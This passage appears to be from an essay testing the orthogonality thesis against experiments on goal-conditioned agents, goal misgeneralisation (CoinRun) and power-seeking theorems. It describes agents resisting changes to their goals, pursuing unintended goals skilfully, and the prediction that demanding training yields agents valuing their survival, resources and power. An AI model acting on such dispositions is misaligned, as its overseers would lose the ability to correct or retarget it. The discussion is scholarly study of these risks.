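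### Is a supplied goal a final goal?

A taxi driver takes one passenger to the airport and the next to a hospital, but neither destination is the driver's final goal. Similarly, an instructed agent may have one standing disposition, to do whatever its input specifies. If so, a new input would change only what the agent must do to follow its instructions, and an experiment with a thousand different inputs would test a thousand instrumental goals and at most one final goal.

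Bostrom's account of final goals suggests a way to distinguish an agent whose final goal is to reach cell 5 from one whose final goal is only to follow its current input. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal if it still has that goal in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to it. Suppose a button in the five-cell corridor changes the agent's goal input from cell 5 to cell 1. The first agent has a reason to avoid the button, but the second does not.

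The robot experiments didn't include a test like this. The closest one for language models is a simulated investment fund in which Menon and colleagues changed the assigned goal partway through. The models that reliably switched to the new goal probably didn't hold the original as a final goal, and those that kept pursuing the original may have missed the change. Some coding agents drifted much more from one assigned goal than from its opposite, so language models can also have dispositions that don't come from their prompts.

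An argument from Armstrong helps answer this objection. People with a gun to their head may work hard at whatever the gunman demands. The threat changes what they work on but not how intelligent they are. Armstrong proposes combining both roles in one program, with one part checking whether the demands are met and the other working to avoid punishment. Together they form an intelligent agent that pursues the gunman's goal. *Orthogonality* makes a similar argument without the threat. If one mind can work out how to make tiny titanium cubes when it is paid to, another could do the same calculations and act on them directly, without payment.

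An engineer can give a goal-conditioned policy a single permanent goal by fixing its goal input. If g is always 5, the policy π(a | s, g) becomes π₅(a | s), which walks to cell 5 from anywhere in the corridor and accepts no other goal. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so π₅ has the goal of reaching cell 5.

This reply is convincing if a final goal is just the outcome that an agent's behaviour reliably produces. But by that definition the rule "always go right" has a final goal too, and few people would say it cares about cell 5. The reply is also weaker for language models, because a model with a permanent system prompt keeps its other dispositions, which could override the prompt. Experiments with supplied goals therefore show that a skill can serve a goal, but we need a further argument, like Armstrong's,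 to conclude that an agent could have that goal as its final one.

### From the tested goals to almost any goal

The experiments cover a small and favourable selection of goals. Researchers chose goals that they could score, usually ones that the training data covered. XLand's formulas can't refer to doors or food, and the network that trained on goals in three rooms did poorly on goals in the fourth. Most of the robots are also far from highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Language models are much more capable, but the fund experiment used goals that many people already have, profit and low emissions.

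Some goals also require concepts that a weak agent lacks. An agent that receives only its cell number can't have the goal of keeping the corridor warm, because it has no way to represent temperature. Intelligence and goals are therefore not fully independent in weak agents, as Bostrom accepts. Armstrong's narrower claim is only about highly intelligent agents, so this doesn't affect it.

The case for extending the results to such agents rests mainly on argument. Armstrong argues that if no efficient agent could have some goal G, then a human society that badly wanted to design one would have to fail, even with huge resources and a million years. Every possible form of reinforcement learning and every evolutionary process would also have to fail to produce one.

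He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Anyone who built one could connect it to a less capable agent with goal G. The agent could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best achieves G. Someone who denies the thesis must explain why this couldn't work, or why nobody could build an oracle.

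Some goal-conditioned systems are small working examples of this arrangement. An agent with a successor measure uses the same predictions for every reward function, so changing the reward doesn't reduce its ability to predict.

The planner MPPI fits the oracle argument even more closely, because it could use a perfect simulator. But it failed at the handstand, so an agent with accurate predictions can still fail if it doesn't consider the right actions. The oracle argument works best if the oracle can also suggest good plans.

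This evidence modestly supports the possibility version of the thesis. It includes real cases in which the same knowledge serves very different goals, and no feasible goal that every kind of agent fails to pursue. The support is only modest because the possibility version requires just one suitable agent per goal, so the failure of any particular robot or language model could hardly count against it.

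### What it costs to keep goals and skills separate

Another objection is that efficient agents don't keep their goals separate from their skills. A planner can have a model of the world, a search procedure and a reward function as separate parts, so a new goal requires only a new reward function. But a policy such as "always go right", trained on one reward function, has no separate goal to replace.

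Keeping goals and skills separate makes an agent less efficient. An agent that must be ready for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. On the humanoid, for example, MPPI was far slower than Meta Motivo, which had prepared its policies in advance. Developers who need only a few kinds of behaviour therefore have good reason to build agents that mix goals and skills.

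This objection is a strong reason to doubt that practical agents will switch freely between goals. It is much weaker against the orthogonality thesis, because the extra resources go towards keeping many goals available. An agent that will only ever make paperclips can specialise in paperclips, and the objection doesn't imply that this takes more resources than specialising in anything else. The amount of training a mind would need also doesn't determine whether it is possible.

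To test the strong form of the thesis, researchers would need to compare an agent that pursues a goal for its own sake with one that pursues the same goal for some other reason. Experiments on goal-conditioned agents mostly compare one goal with another, or a general agent with a specialist. A low score on a goal may reflect sparse data or a poor training method, neither of which shows that having the goal is inherently difficult.

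Reversing a goal is a somewhat better test, because the agent needs the same knowledge of the game to win or to lose. Ngo gives the example of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and scores the outcomes. Reversing the scores produces a program that is good at losing. The chess computer Deep Blue would have been harder to convert, because its designers built in many rules of thumb specifically for winning.

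Language models were also worse at judging games under a reversed rule. This was mostly because of the familiar words "winner" and "loser", so the reversed goal itself was evidently not much harder. Even if every language model had failed, the tree search would show that a simple agent can pursue the reversed goal.

The agents in these experiments didn't redesign themselves, so the results don't test the part of the strong form that is most open to dispute. Yudkowsky accepts that the strong form would be wrong if an agent had special difficulty making sure it kept pursuing certain goals as it modified itself. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered this a significant possibility for powerful systems, though not the most likely one.

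### How training links skills to goals

The version of the thesis about training is much easier to test, and the evidence is mostly against it. As Ngo points out, an agent trained only on a very simple task will never develop complex skills, so the choice of objective limits how intelligent the agent becomes. The training data affects both its skills and its goals.

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* makes a similar argument from the history of AI. Chess engines only play chess and protein-folding models only predict how proteins fold, so narrow objectives seem to provide too little information to produce general intelligence. The essay's claim that language models do poorly with images and physical environments is out of date, but they have since improved through training on broader data, which fits its main argument. XLand's agents also became broadly capable by practising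 a huge variety of goals.

However, a system doesn't have to acquire its intelligence while pursuing the goal it ends up with. Ngo describes a model that first learns from a large collection of text and then receives its goals in a second stage of training. If the first stage provides most of the capability and the second most of the goals, the training version of the thesis would be mostly true of such a model. Instruction-tuned language models partly fit this description, because the same model can work for profit or for low emissions. But the stages also affect each other. For example, training SIMA 2 to play games made it worse at mathematics and science.

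Two works extend the objection by appealing to evolution and competition. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Similarly, the skills of the agents in the experiments depend heavily on the goals and movements in their training. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, goals that favour greater intelligence and more options will have an advantage. It accepts that other goals are logically possible, so its claim is about which agents are likely to last. The experiments can't test this claim, because their agents didn't compete to survive.

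### Goal misgeneralisation

Training can also give an agent the intended skills but the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

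This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if pursuing a different goal from the intended one. Langosco and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary failure by asking whether an agent pursuing some reward would be more likely to take the observed path than a policy that isn't optimising anything. If so, and the path earns little of the intended reward, the goal has misgeneralised.

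Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. Their main example is an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that demonstrated that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent skilfully kept following the bot, even though it could observe the repeated penalties it received. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability.

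These agents are useful evidence because they avoid the objection about supplied goals. The CoinRun agent receives no goal as an input, so whatever it pursues comes from its trained network. Small changes in training can produce agents with similar skills and different goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin. This supports the possibility version of the thesis on a small scale, since avoiding obstacles is equally useful for reaching the coin or the end of the level.

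*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how an agent could become more skilled while its goal stays wrong. If the agent plans with a model of its world but judges the results with a faulty measure of reward, a more accurate model can make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The same experiments count against the training version, because the mistaken goals weren't arbitrary. Each had been correlated with reward in training, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour such substitutes when they are easier to learn than the intended goal. In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents still tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests.

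The reward function was correct in these games, but it wasn't enough to determine which goal the agent learned. In the original CoinRun levels, rewarding the agent for reaching the coin would have been identical to rewarding it for reaching the end, so both rewards would have produced the same agent. When the coin was placed randomly in 2% of levels, the two rewards could differ only in those levels. The levels that taught the agent to avoid obstacles therefore also influenced which goal it learned.

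It is harder to say exactly what goal these agents have. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, although further tests suggested it had learned to move right. Shah and colleagues explicitly don't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want to achieve it. The results are therefore stronger evidence about goals as patterns of behaviour than about final goals in Bostrom's sense.

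### Retargetable decision-makers

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies how changing a setting, such as a reward function, changes a decision. A decision-maker is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if there is a way of rearranging the setting that turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

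In one example, Pac-Man can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. Pac-Man chooses the outcome with the highest utility, and the utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
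| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Starting from any setting that favours death, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's produces a setting that favours survival. Turner and Tadepalli call this 2-retargetable because each setting that favours death leads to two that favour survival, with no duplicates. In general, they proved that if a decision-maker is n-retargetable from A to B, then among all the rearrangements of any setting,

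number favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

Here, four settings favour survival and two favour death.

In the corridor, the rule "always go right" is not retargetable away from cell 5, because the agent ends there whatever the goal is. The rule "step towards g" is 4-retargetable, because moving the goal from cell 5 to any of the other four cells changes where the agent ends up.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to training. A deep Q-learning algorithm from 2015 couldn't learn to leave the first room of the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of rewards for the items could make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword. It will train an agent to stay in the first room for the key or leave for the sword, depending on which is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

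If this is right, the training version could become more accurate as algorithms improve, because developers could direct the same training process towards more outcomes. But retargetability is a weak form of separation between skills and goals. A Pac-Man that chose its outcome at random would also count as retargetable from death to survival, because it survives by eating fruit in two of the three outcomes, even though it would ignore the utilities. The CoinRun results show that a capable training process may not be retargetable between two outcomes if they always occur together in the data.

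The theorem also implies that agents with different goals may behave alike. Pac-Man must avoid the ghost whether its goal is the cherry or the apple, and staying alive helps with many other goals too. The theorem's result is a count of possible reward functions. It doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power, because developers don't choose reward functions at random.

Arguments about AI risk can also be made without the training version. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses only the claim that making a system highly capable doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The CoinRun agents are a simple example of capability without the intended goal. Ngo adds that if training does link intelligence to certain goals, the link is reassuring only if those goals are safe. He predicts that sufficiently rich and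 difficult training would tend to produce agents that value their own survival, resources and power for their own sake.
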